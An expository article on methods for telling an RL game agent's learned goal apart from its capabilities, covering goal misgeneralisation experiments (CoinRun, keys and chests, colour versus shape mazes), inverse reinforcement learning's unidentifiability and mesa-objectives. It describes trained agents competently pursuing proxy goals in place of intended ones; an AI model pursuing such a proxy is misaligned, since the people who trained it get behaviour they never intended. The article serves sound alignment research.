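# Methods for separating learned goals from capabilities in trained game-playing agents

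## What it means for a trained agent to have a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numbers called rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Games suit this method because they provide clear rules, a score and as many attempts as needed. An agent that plays well has learned skills, such as dodging enemies or finding a path through a maze, and has also learned to pursue a particular outcome. Its score depends on both, so researchers who want to know what the agent is pursuing, rather than how well it does so, also move objects in the game, change the rules or rewards, or examine the agent's neural network.

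### The game, the policy and the critic

A game's state at any moment includes everything about the game that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the player, enemies and walls. The agent chooses an action, then a transition rule produces the next state, sometimes with an element of chance, and the reward function assigns a number to the step. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. An episode is one play from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

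Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and favours reaching rewards sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. In many game suites, a program randomly generates a new level for each episode, so the agent faces a series of related decision processes and has to learn skills that carry over between them.

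An agent's policy maps its observations to probabilities of actions. In game-playing agents, the policy is usually a neural network that takes screen pixels as input and outputs a probability for each button. The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training stops. Its activations are the numbers its units output for a given input, so they change with every frame. A lasting tendency to go right would have to be stored in the weights, while the location of the treasure in the current level, if the network represents it at all, has to be represented in the activations.

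Many agents also learn a value function, V(s), which estimates the expected return from state s. In actor-critic training, the policy (the actor) picks actions and the value function (the critic) supplies feedback on them. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review, describes this feedback as a temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.6 before a jump and 0.8 after it, with no reward in between and γ = 1. The error is +0.2, which means the jump went better than expected, so training raises its probability. Another review, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), reports that the critic's estimate normalises the learning signal, which usually makes training steadier and more efficient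 than adjusting the policy without a critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a policy with a critic in this way.

After training, the actor alone chooses the actions. The critic can still produce estimates, but the actor's choices need not agree with them. The reward function is no longer used either. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, observe that a trained agent's output no longer depends directly on the training objective. What the agent pursues now depends on its weights, which were learned rather than written by hand.

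### Capability and goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) divide what an agent learns into capabilities and goals. They write that capabilities "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics, meaning its transitions between states, and that goals correspond to the reward function.

Goals and capabilities are easiest to separate in agents that plan. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give the example of PlaNet, an agent that learns a transition model to predict the next state and a separate reward model to predict the reward. PlaNet generates many candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and ranks them by predicted reward. An engineer could improve the transition model without changing the reward model. Ngo and colleagues point out that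 if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions can lead to worse results, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained are model-free networks that map pixels to actions, with no separate component for the goal. Their goals and capabilities can therefore be distinguished only roughly. Training may have tied a skill to a target, so that the network can time a jump only when it is on the way to the exit.

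An agent's capabilities are what it can bring about in its environment, which may be more than it actually does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally counts a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning gets it to do the task well there, and does so quickly compared with learning the task from scratch.

The intended objective, which Langosco and colleagues write as R, is the goal the designers meant the training reward to teach. The behavioural objective, R′, is the goal that best describes what the trained agent does, both in training and outside it. A proxy coincides with the intended objective in training but can diverge from it later. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation when it stays competent out of distribution, in situations unlike those of its training, but pursues something other than R. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, describes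 such an agent as behaving like an R′-maximiser in both training and testing, while its behaviour matches an R-maximiser's only in training. If the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal, that is a capability failure.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem from a badly written reward function. An agent that exploits a badly written reward function scores high on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores low on a reward function that may be correct.

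### A corridor with a coin

A toy case shows how these terms apply. An agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. On each turn it can step left, step right or wait. Reaching a coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward, and the episode ends after 40 turns if the agent hasn't reached the coin. In every training level the agent starts somewhere in cells 0 to 5 and the coin is in cell 10. A gate between them opens and shuts in a visible rhythm, and its position varies from level to level. Stepping into the gate while it is shut also ends the episode. The time limit is short enough that rewards don't need discounting, so γ is 1 and every episode scores either 1 or 0.

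Three trained agents each score 1 on every training level. The coin-seeker steps towards the coin. The right-goer steps right wherever the coin is. The freezer also reaches the coin, but only because its network responds to the familiar picture of a coin at the right-hand edge. More training levels of the same kind would not distinguish the coin-seeker from the right-goer, because stepping right and stepping towards the coin are the same action in all of them.

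In a new level, the agent starts in cell 5, with the gate in cell 8 and the coin in cell 0. The coin-seeker walks five steps left and scores 1. The right-goer waits for the gate to open, walks through to cell 10 and stays there until time runs out. The freezer never leaves cell 5. The right-goer and the freezer both score 0, so distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from capability failure requires looking at their trajectories. The right-goer's correct timing at the gate is evidence that a skill has survived the change of level. Without the gate, an agent with a jammed "right" button would follow the same path as the right-goer.

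Hubinger and colleagues described an earlier thought experiment of this type, a maze in which all the doors are red during training. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, but they no longer do if the doors are painted blue. Langosco and colleagues later produced the effect in real networks. In the best-known case, the platform game CoinRun, agents generally ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level.

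The same agent can fail competently or incompetently, depending on what the experimenter changes. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world by following an expert partner. It got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. The competent failure scored far lower than the incompetent one, since an agent that does nothing ends up near zero.

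Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earn little reward in the test while still acting in a goal-directed way. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the test setting. The agent that goes right meets the first definition, but to meet the second it would also have to learn to fetch a coin from the left after only brief retraining. The added condition is sensible, because if an agent cannot walk left, its failure to do so reveals little about its goal. However, checking this condition requires an extra experiment, since a video of the agent's behaviour is not enough.

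### A description or a cause

"The right-goer has the goal of going right" can mean that this description predicts what the agent does. This descriptive sense comes from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by treating it as if it had aims. Shah and colleagues adopt this sense explicitly. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and they do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it. Hubinger and colleagues similarly define the behavioural objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the agent's behaviour.

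Any system can be described as having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap. Describing an agent by a goal is useful only when the description is shorter than a full list of the agent's actions and still predicts what the agent does in new levels. Formal measures of goal-directedness try to make this requirement precise.

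The same sentence can also mean that a variable inside the network specifies where the agent is heading, and that altering this variable changes the agent's behaviour. This is the causal sense, and such a variable is a goal representation. Hubinger and colleagues define a stricter version, the mesa-objective, as the criterion a network applies when it searches internally over possible actions or plans. Under Ngo and colleagues' somewhat weaker definition, a policy has "internally-represented goals" if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, even if the predictions are only implicit in the weights. They call it an open question how far existing model-free policies do this. A goal representation in the broad sense doesn't require search. For example, a unit that holds a target location and feeds a simple walking routine would qualify.

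Two agents that go right could take identical actions in every level anyone could build, yet work differently inside. In the first, the weights simply favour "right" whenever the way is clear. In the second, a few units store the number of a target cell, which training has fixed at 10, and the rest of the network steers towards that cell. No behavioural test can distinguish the two agents, but setting the second agent's target units to 3 makes it walk to cell 3, while the first has no such units to change.

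A network can contain information about a target without having that target as its goal. The right-goer's activations might record exactly where the coin is without that record influencing its steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moved across text-rendered grids to a goal square. They trained a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations, to label each cell of the grid. It labelled the true goal cell correctly in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on grid size, though it tended to label neighbouring cells as the goal too. They then replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Editing a single layer had no effect at the sort of positions where the probe had read the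 map. The agent's choices changed only when the edit covered all layers at once, and only at the positions that held the grid itself or came just before the answer. The map may be a by-product that the agent doesn't use, or the information may be spread so widely that a small edit can't change the agent's choices. The probe results can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiments were also preliminary, and the agent got its goal from a prompt rather than from training.

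Internal evidence can also help with the opposite mistake, which is to take poor play for the absence of a goal. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the map that their probe had decoded and compared them with the agent's errors. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one. Some of that must be chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Still, the result suggests that part of the bad play came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid, which is a shortfall of capability.

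Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either sense supports an objective measurement. Their main worry is granularity. When a mouse runs to the cheese, its goal could be this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Using a probe doesn't settle the question, because someone has to decide which candidate goals to train it on. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right about any claim to have found *the* goal of an agent, but it is a much weaker objection to comparisons between candidate goals. If the coin and the right-hand end of a level lie in opposite directions, we can test which one the right-goer heads for without a theory of what wanting is.

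### What each method tests

Moving objects, changing the rules and scoring candidate goals against behaviour all provide evidence about an agent's goal in the descriptive sense. Researchers can find candidates for a causal goal by reading the agent's activations, and can test directly whether a candidate affects behaviour by editing those activations.

Revaluation tests change the worth of an outcome or the route to it. They fall between the two senses of having a goal because they use behaviour as evidence of something internal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) write that combining goals with new knowledge about the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, and classic animal experiments test for this ability. For example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat, given minimal training, stops running to the old spot, psychologists take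 that as evidence of a goal representation. If it keeps running there, they consider the run a habit. A game-playing network with fixed weights can pass such a test only if its observations include information about what has changed.

| Method | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter observes | Sense of "goal" tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | Where the target lies relative to its proxies | Where the agent goes, and how competently | Descriptive |
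| Changing the rules or the winning condition | The transitions, or what counts as a win | Whether play adapts | Descriptive |
| Revaluation | The worth of an outcome, or the route to it | Whether earlier choices change without retraining on them | Descriptive, with indirect evidence of a cause |
| Scoring candidate goals | The reward function proposed as an explanation | How well each candidate predicts the actions | Descriptive |
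| Reading the critic and the activations | The observations fed to the network | Value estimates and the output of probes | Causal, but only as a source of candidates |
| Editing activations or weights | Numbers inside the network | Whether the agent competently heads somewhere else | Causal |

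## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy, or a record of play, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem. One intended use was to work out what reward a natural system is optimising, and an experimenter with a trained game-playing agent has much the same question. IRL rarely gives a single answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

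### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose an observer knows a game's transition rule and sees the agent's whole policy π. If π is optimal for a reward function R, then the agent can't gain in any state by taking some other action once and going back to π afterwards. The converse also holds. For a given game and policy, the value of a state is a weighted sum of rewards, so each of these "no gain" conditions is a linear inequality in R. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem as

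(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities when the agent follows π and when it takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under π.

Inequalities like these define a region of reward functions. If a reward function R lies in the region, so do 2R and R/10. The region also contains R = 0, because every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. Ng and Russell chose one by a rule of thumb, preferring reward functions that are zero in most states and that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a usable answer, but the preference comes from the researcher and not from the behaviour.

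### Reward changes that leave optimal play alone

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies all returns by it, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant c to the reward for each step also preserves the ranking in a game that never ends, since every policy collects the same extra c/(1 − γ). In a game that ends, the added constant can change the ranking, because losing a point per turn gives an agent a reason to finish quickly, while gaining a point per turn gives it a reason to prolong the game.

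A less obvious change is potential shaping. Designers often add bonuses to guide learning, for example for getting nearer to the exit, and a careless bonus can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one form of bonus never does. Pick any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 once the episode is over. The new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

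R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), because discounting multiplies that step's reward by γ. The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do the matching terms at every later step, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

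As a numerical check, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in room A. It can leave through an exit for a reward of 6, or walk to room B, where it can wait or take a treasure for a reward of 10. Collecting either reward ends the episode. Let Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 20.

| Move | R | γΦ(s′) | Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to exit | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A to B | 0 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| Wait in B | 0 | 18 | 20 | −2 |
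| Take the treasure in B | 10 | 0 | 20 | −10 |

Under R, the exit is worth 6 and the treasure 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under R′, the exit is worth 4 and the treasure 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Both returns are lower by Φ(A) = 2, so the treasure is still better by 3. Yet anyone who read R′ as a list of the agent's likes and dislikes would conclude that it dislikes treasure, because taking it gives −10. The agent takes it anyway because waiting gives −2 a turn, a discounted total of −20 if it waits forever.

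The two reward functions are equivalent only for an agent that looks far enough ahead. An agent that cared only about its next reward would take the exit under R and walk to B under R′. So whether a difference in reward affects behaviour depends partly on how the agent plans.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the game, any other added reward may change the best policy. If the observer knows the transition rule, further changes to the reward become undetectable from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. Suppose a lever opens one of two chests with equal probability. Putting five coins in each chest gives the same average as putting ten in one and none in the other, so a return-maximising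 agent behaves the same way under both arrangements until the odds change.

Watching an agent learn doesn't necessarily reveal its goal either. Some learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function with one that receives none but starts with Q-values set from the same function. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An observer therefore can't tell extra reward from prior knowledge, at least for the algorithms the proof covers.

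### What more environments can settle

Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that the right experiment would remove from ambiguity that no experiment can remove, which they call representational unidentifiability. The latter includes the all-zero reward and any change of units or baseline. For example, an agent with rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states behaves in every environment like one with rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In Amin and Singh's environments, which never end, both sets of rewards represent the same incentives.

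Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would produce different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environment that the observer used. The coin-seeker and the right-goer in the corridor are one example. Amin and Singh's example is a maze in which the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarded too. In a further maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. If γ were 0.8 and there were no other rewards, an agent choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 would have to value y at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

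An experimenter who can change the environment at will can measure the whole reward function from the agent's choices. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states. It pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state, which halves the candidates each round. The procedure then measures the reward of every other state by letting the agent either stay there for good or accept a lottery between the best state and the worst.

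Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0 and another state 0.3. Offered a gamble in place of that third state, the agent accepts a 50 per cent chance of the best state, refuses 25 per cent and accepts 37.5 per cent. After these three rounds, the experimenter knows the state's value lies between 0.25 and 0.375. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error.

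Real experimenters can't rewire a game so freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many variants they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. They then let an algorithm choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its worst error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up, points out that the ambiguity remains even when a human and an agent cooperate on the inference, if they only ever share one environment.

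These results rest on several assumptions:

- The agent plays optimally in every environment, including ones it has never met.
- Its reward function stays the same throughout, depends only on the state and isn't constant.
- The observer knows the transition rule and the discount factor.
- The observer sees the agent's policy, or at least samples of its play.
- The available environments are varied enough to separate the candidate rewards.

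Restricting rewards to functions of the state rules out most potential shaping, since a shaped reward generally depends on the states before and after a move. If the observer allows rewards that depend on both states, rearranging the walls cannot reveal the shaping, because the cancellation in the proof holds under any transition rule. This matters little for prediction, since the same play is optimal under the shaped and unshaped rewards in all those mazes.

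Optimal play is a much bigger assumption. Arghal and colleagues call the conditions for identifying a goal this way strong, and think they are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also seem doubtful for game-playing networks, because a network with fixed weights applies the same learned function to each rewired maze instead of solving the maze from scratch. If the network walks away from y, this counts under IRL as evidence that y is worth little, but the network may never have learned to turn round.

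### One policy, several planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent without assuming that it plays optimally. They were concerned with human preferences, but their formal setting covers any policy. They separate capability from goal by describing an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and p is a planner that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

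Consider an agent that faces two doors and always takes the left one. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent: takes the door that pays more | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Perverse: takes the door that pays less | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Indifferent: takes the left door whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Left |

The indifferent planner produces the same behaviour if the reward is instead 1 for the right-hand door. In that case, the agent's goal is to go right, and it always fails. The behaviour does not rule this out, and an indifferent planner can make any reward function compatible with any policy in the same way.

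Observing the agent with more doors or on more levels doesn't settle what its goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the goal stays ambiguous even for an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly. If a reward function gives 1 to whichever action the agent takes in each state, a planner that always picks the largest immediate reward will reproduce the policy exactly. Whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

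Preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner p and reward function R. Any pair that fits can generate the policy with a short extra instruction that applies p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The artificial pairs come close to that minimum because a short program can build them from the policy. The perverse planner and its reversed reward function add only two minus signs to the program for the sensible pair.

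They add that the sensible account of a human being is probably more complex than these artificial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This claim is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and it is weaker for a small game-playing agent, since "finds paths well and heads right" may be nearly the shortest description of what such an agent does. In that case the sensible account is about as simple as the artificial ones, so simplicity still doesn't identify the goal.

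Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible reward or a roughly rational planner, and that observers can't get these from behaviour. One common assumption is noisy rationality, which means that an agent takes better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this assumption is misleading when an agent repeats the same kind of mistake. If an agent always gets stuck in the same corner, an observer who assumes noisy rationality would take this as evidence that the agent likes the corner.

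### What an experimenter knows about a trained agent

Unlike someone inferring human preferences, the designers of a trained network know the training reward and know that training raised the agent's score on it. This is a good reason to set aside the perverse planner, which fits the behaviour but doesn't explain how the policy came to exist. But knowing the reward doesn't show whether the agent pursues it or a proxy. Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity with the one in IRL. When several features of a level predict the reward equally well, we can know the true reward function and still not know which of them the agent learned to follow. Moving the coin rules out some candidates but may leave others. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be heading right or heading for a tall, left-facing wall.

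The experimenter can also return the agent to the same state a thousand times and record what it does. This reveals more of the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even when the whole policy is known. Retraining is more informative because it provides evidence about the process that produced the policy. Training a similar network maps a reward function to a policy, so it can stand in for the unknown planner. The experimenter could train some new agents to fetch the coin and others to reach the right-hand end, then see which group the original agent resembles, including in its mistakes.

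Langosco and colleagues mention a model of this type, in which the expected behaviour for a goal is whatever training on that goal produces, but they say it is usually intractable to compute. The comparison agents would also need to train on levels where the coin and the right-hand end are in different places, because on the original levels the two rewards would be identical, and so would the training. Shah and colleagues' brief-retraining test is easier to run. If the agent passes it, the idea that it wanted the coin but lacked the skill to get it becomes a poor explanation of its behaviour.

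Finally, the experimenter can inspect and edit the network, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only the map from states to actions. Edits can distinguish agents that behave identically, such as two that both go right, only one of which stores a target. The perverse planner matters even less here. If some units score the options and later units pick the highest, relabelling the scores as penalties and the later units as penalty-minimising changes only the description.

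None of this refutes the argument. An experimenter still has to decide whether a given variable represents something like value or a belief about where things are, and a model-free network may have no separate part for either. But trained agents require only a fairly modest assumption, roughly that an agent is about as competent in a new level as similar training usually makes agents in similar levels. Experiments can test this assumption, which makes it much safer than a general theory of rational behaviour.

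### The same goal with different beliefs

Knowing the goal of a perfectly rational agent doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent that maximises expected utility according to its own world model will do when its environment changes. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the training environment exactly. At first they also assume that the observer can see the agent's utility.

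One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody observes the types directly. Two of the types naturally have a certain blood-pressure reading. The system then moves to a clinic where a second drug gives every patient that reading. The training data show how those two types respond to each treatment at that reading, but not how the other three would respond when the drug produces it.

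Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on all the training data but make different predictions for the new clinic. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients there and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. Two agents with the same goal and training record, one using each model, would therefore choose opposite treatments.

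The general results bound how much better one decision could look than another from the agent's point of view. This gap can be at most 1. If its lowest possible value is above zero, the agent is sure to prefer the first decision. In the medical example, the bounds rule out neither treatment, and they loosen further as the assumptions weaken.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible lead of treatment 1 | Lowest possible lead of treatment 0 |
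|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match training exactly; utility known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90 per cent of cases where the true outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The change is of an unknown kind, but 90 per cent of patients now have the reading | −0.55 | −1 |
| Nothing is known about the change except which variable it affects | −1 | −1 |

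The last row holds for any training data. If the agent learns that a variable has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Prediction is easier when the new condition was already common in training, and when the agent is grounded in several environments. The proxy row is the most relevant to goal misgeneralisation. The observer doesn't need to know how the proxy and the true outcome relate in the new environment, but without a known relation in training, the bounds would also widen to −1.

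These limits show that a surprising choice in a new level doesn't necessarily mean the agent has a different goal. An agent might avoid a coin on an icy platform because it doesn't value coins, or because it has encountered ice only in levels where it died for other reasons. The limits are worst cases for agents that optimise perfectly, so they don't show how often real game-playing agents surprise their observers.

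An observer can recover an agent's beliefs more easily when the observer controls its goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that extracts an approximate transition function from the policy of a sufficiently competent goal-conditioned agent, which receives its goal as part of its input. The guaranteed accuracy improves with the depth of the goals the agent can handle, and the guarantee is trivial for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The method requires giving the same agent many known goals, while Amin and Singh's requires the agent to already know how each new maze works. The standard CoinRun agent meets neither condition, because it receives no goal as input and may be wrong about a level it has never seen. An observer therefore has to estimate its goal and its beliefs together.

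## Moving the target away from its proxies

If the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, moving the coin is an obvious way to test whether the agent pursues the coin or the right-hand end. Most of the evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes from experiments like this. They require no access to the network, but they need careful controls, because an agent can fail to reach a coin it is pursuing or reach one by accident.

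### The procedure

The experimenter first lists goals that would have earned full reward in training. For CoinRun, these might be "reach the coin", "go right" and "reach the end wall". The experimenter then builds levels in which these goals lead to different routes. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish the last two, so they need a separate test. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right.

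The agent then plays the new levels with its weights frozen, so that it doesn't start learning the intended goal from the rewards it collects. The experimenter sorts the episodes by outcome, such as getting the coin, reaching the end without it, or dying on the way.

An agent that reaches neither place may have lost its skill, so the experimenter also needs a measure of competence that doesn't depend on the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, used episode length. In their small mazes, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random one took 96. An average close to 4 in a new test therefore means the agent is still heading directly for an object.

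They also measured how often agents reach an object by accident. They placed an invisible object in mazes with the yellow line that the agents had learned to find, and the agents stepped on the object on their way to the line about 20 per cent of the time. So when an agent chooses between two objects in these mazes, the strongest preference the test can show is about 80 per cent for one of them.

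Testing one agent over a thousand episodes gives a precise estimate of what that agent does, but it can't show whether the same training would produce the same goal again. Finding that out requires training and testing many agents.

### Coins, corners and keys

The CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin had trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin, worth 10 points, next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, but in the test they put it anywhere the agent could reach.

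The baseline for hitting the coin by luck is how often a policy would hit it if the coin were invisible to it. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level hit it more often than this, so it is slightly too strong to say that they ignore the coin. Seeing the coin seems to have had some influence on their path, although much less than their tendency to move right.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced this further. The network and the training algorithm could therefore learn to fetch coins from anywhere. The original agents went right because their training had given them no reason to learn this, not because the network was incapable of it.

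A second experiment used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and in the test the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on the corner until the region was quite large. Comparing this with the CoinRun result suggests that agents may learn more from a few levels with the target far from its usual place than from many levels with it slightly displaced, though the two games differ too much to be sure. Other researchers have since edited the activations of a similar maze agent to redirect it.

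In both of these experiments the proxy fitted the training levels perfectly, but the third, keys and chests, shows that an agent can learn a proxy that doesn't. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

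The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this objective because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests, and because picking up a key in training usually led to opening a chest.

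### Colour or shape

Location was the proxy in the first two experiments. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the target, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place during training so that no location could serve as a proxy. In the test, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the agent could reach the gem without going through the line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102).

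Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the game's images can erase objects in them, which complicates the natural interpretation that the agent learned to seek yellow things. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the network receives it, so a cell in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, lines disappeared completely about half the time and gems about 20 per cent of the time.

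Suppose an agent has no preference between the gem and the line. It heads for whichever it can see, and when it can see both or neither, it is equally likely to reach either one first. The gem is visible in 80 per cent of levels and the line in 50 per cent, so this agent would reach the gem first in 50 + (80 − 50)/2 = 65 per cent of levels. The line's lower visibility could therefore account for a good part of the 89 per cent, though probably not all of it.

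Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the difference by redrawing the objects in pure colours and using 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends. This also cut training time from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They first trained 100 agents to find the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference.

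When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. The same training had apparently produced some agents that chose by colour and others that chose by shape.

Their proposed explanation is that the network receives colour only as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find the yellow line using either, and training doesn't favour one over the other. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both objects.

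They tested this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Their choices in that test predicted their choices between the yellow gem and the red line fairly well (R² = 0.56). But the explanation is incomplete. Agents trained to find a red line on black had only one channel available, so the researchers expected them to agree. Instead, the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

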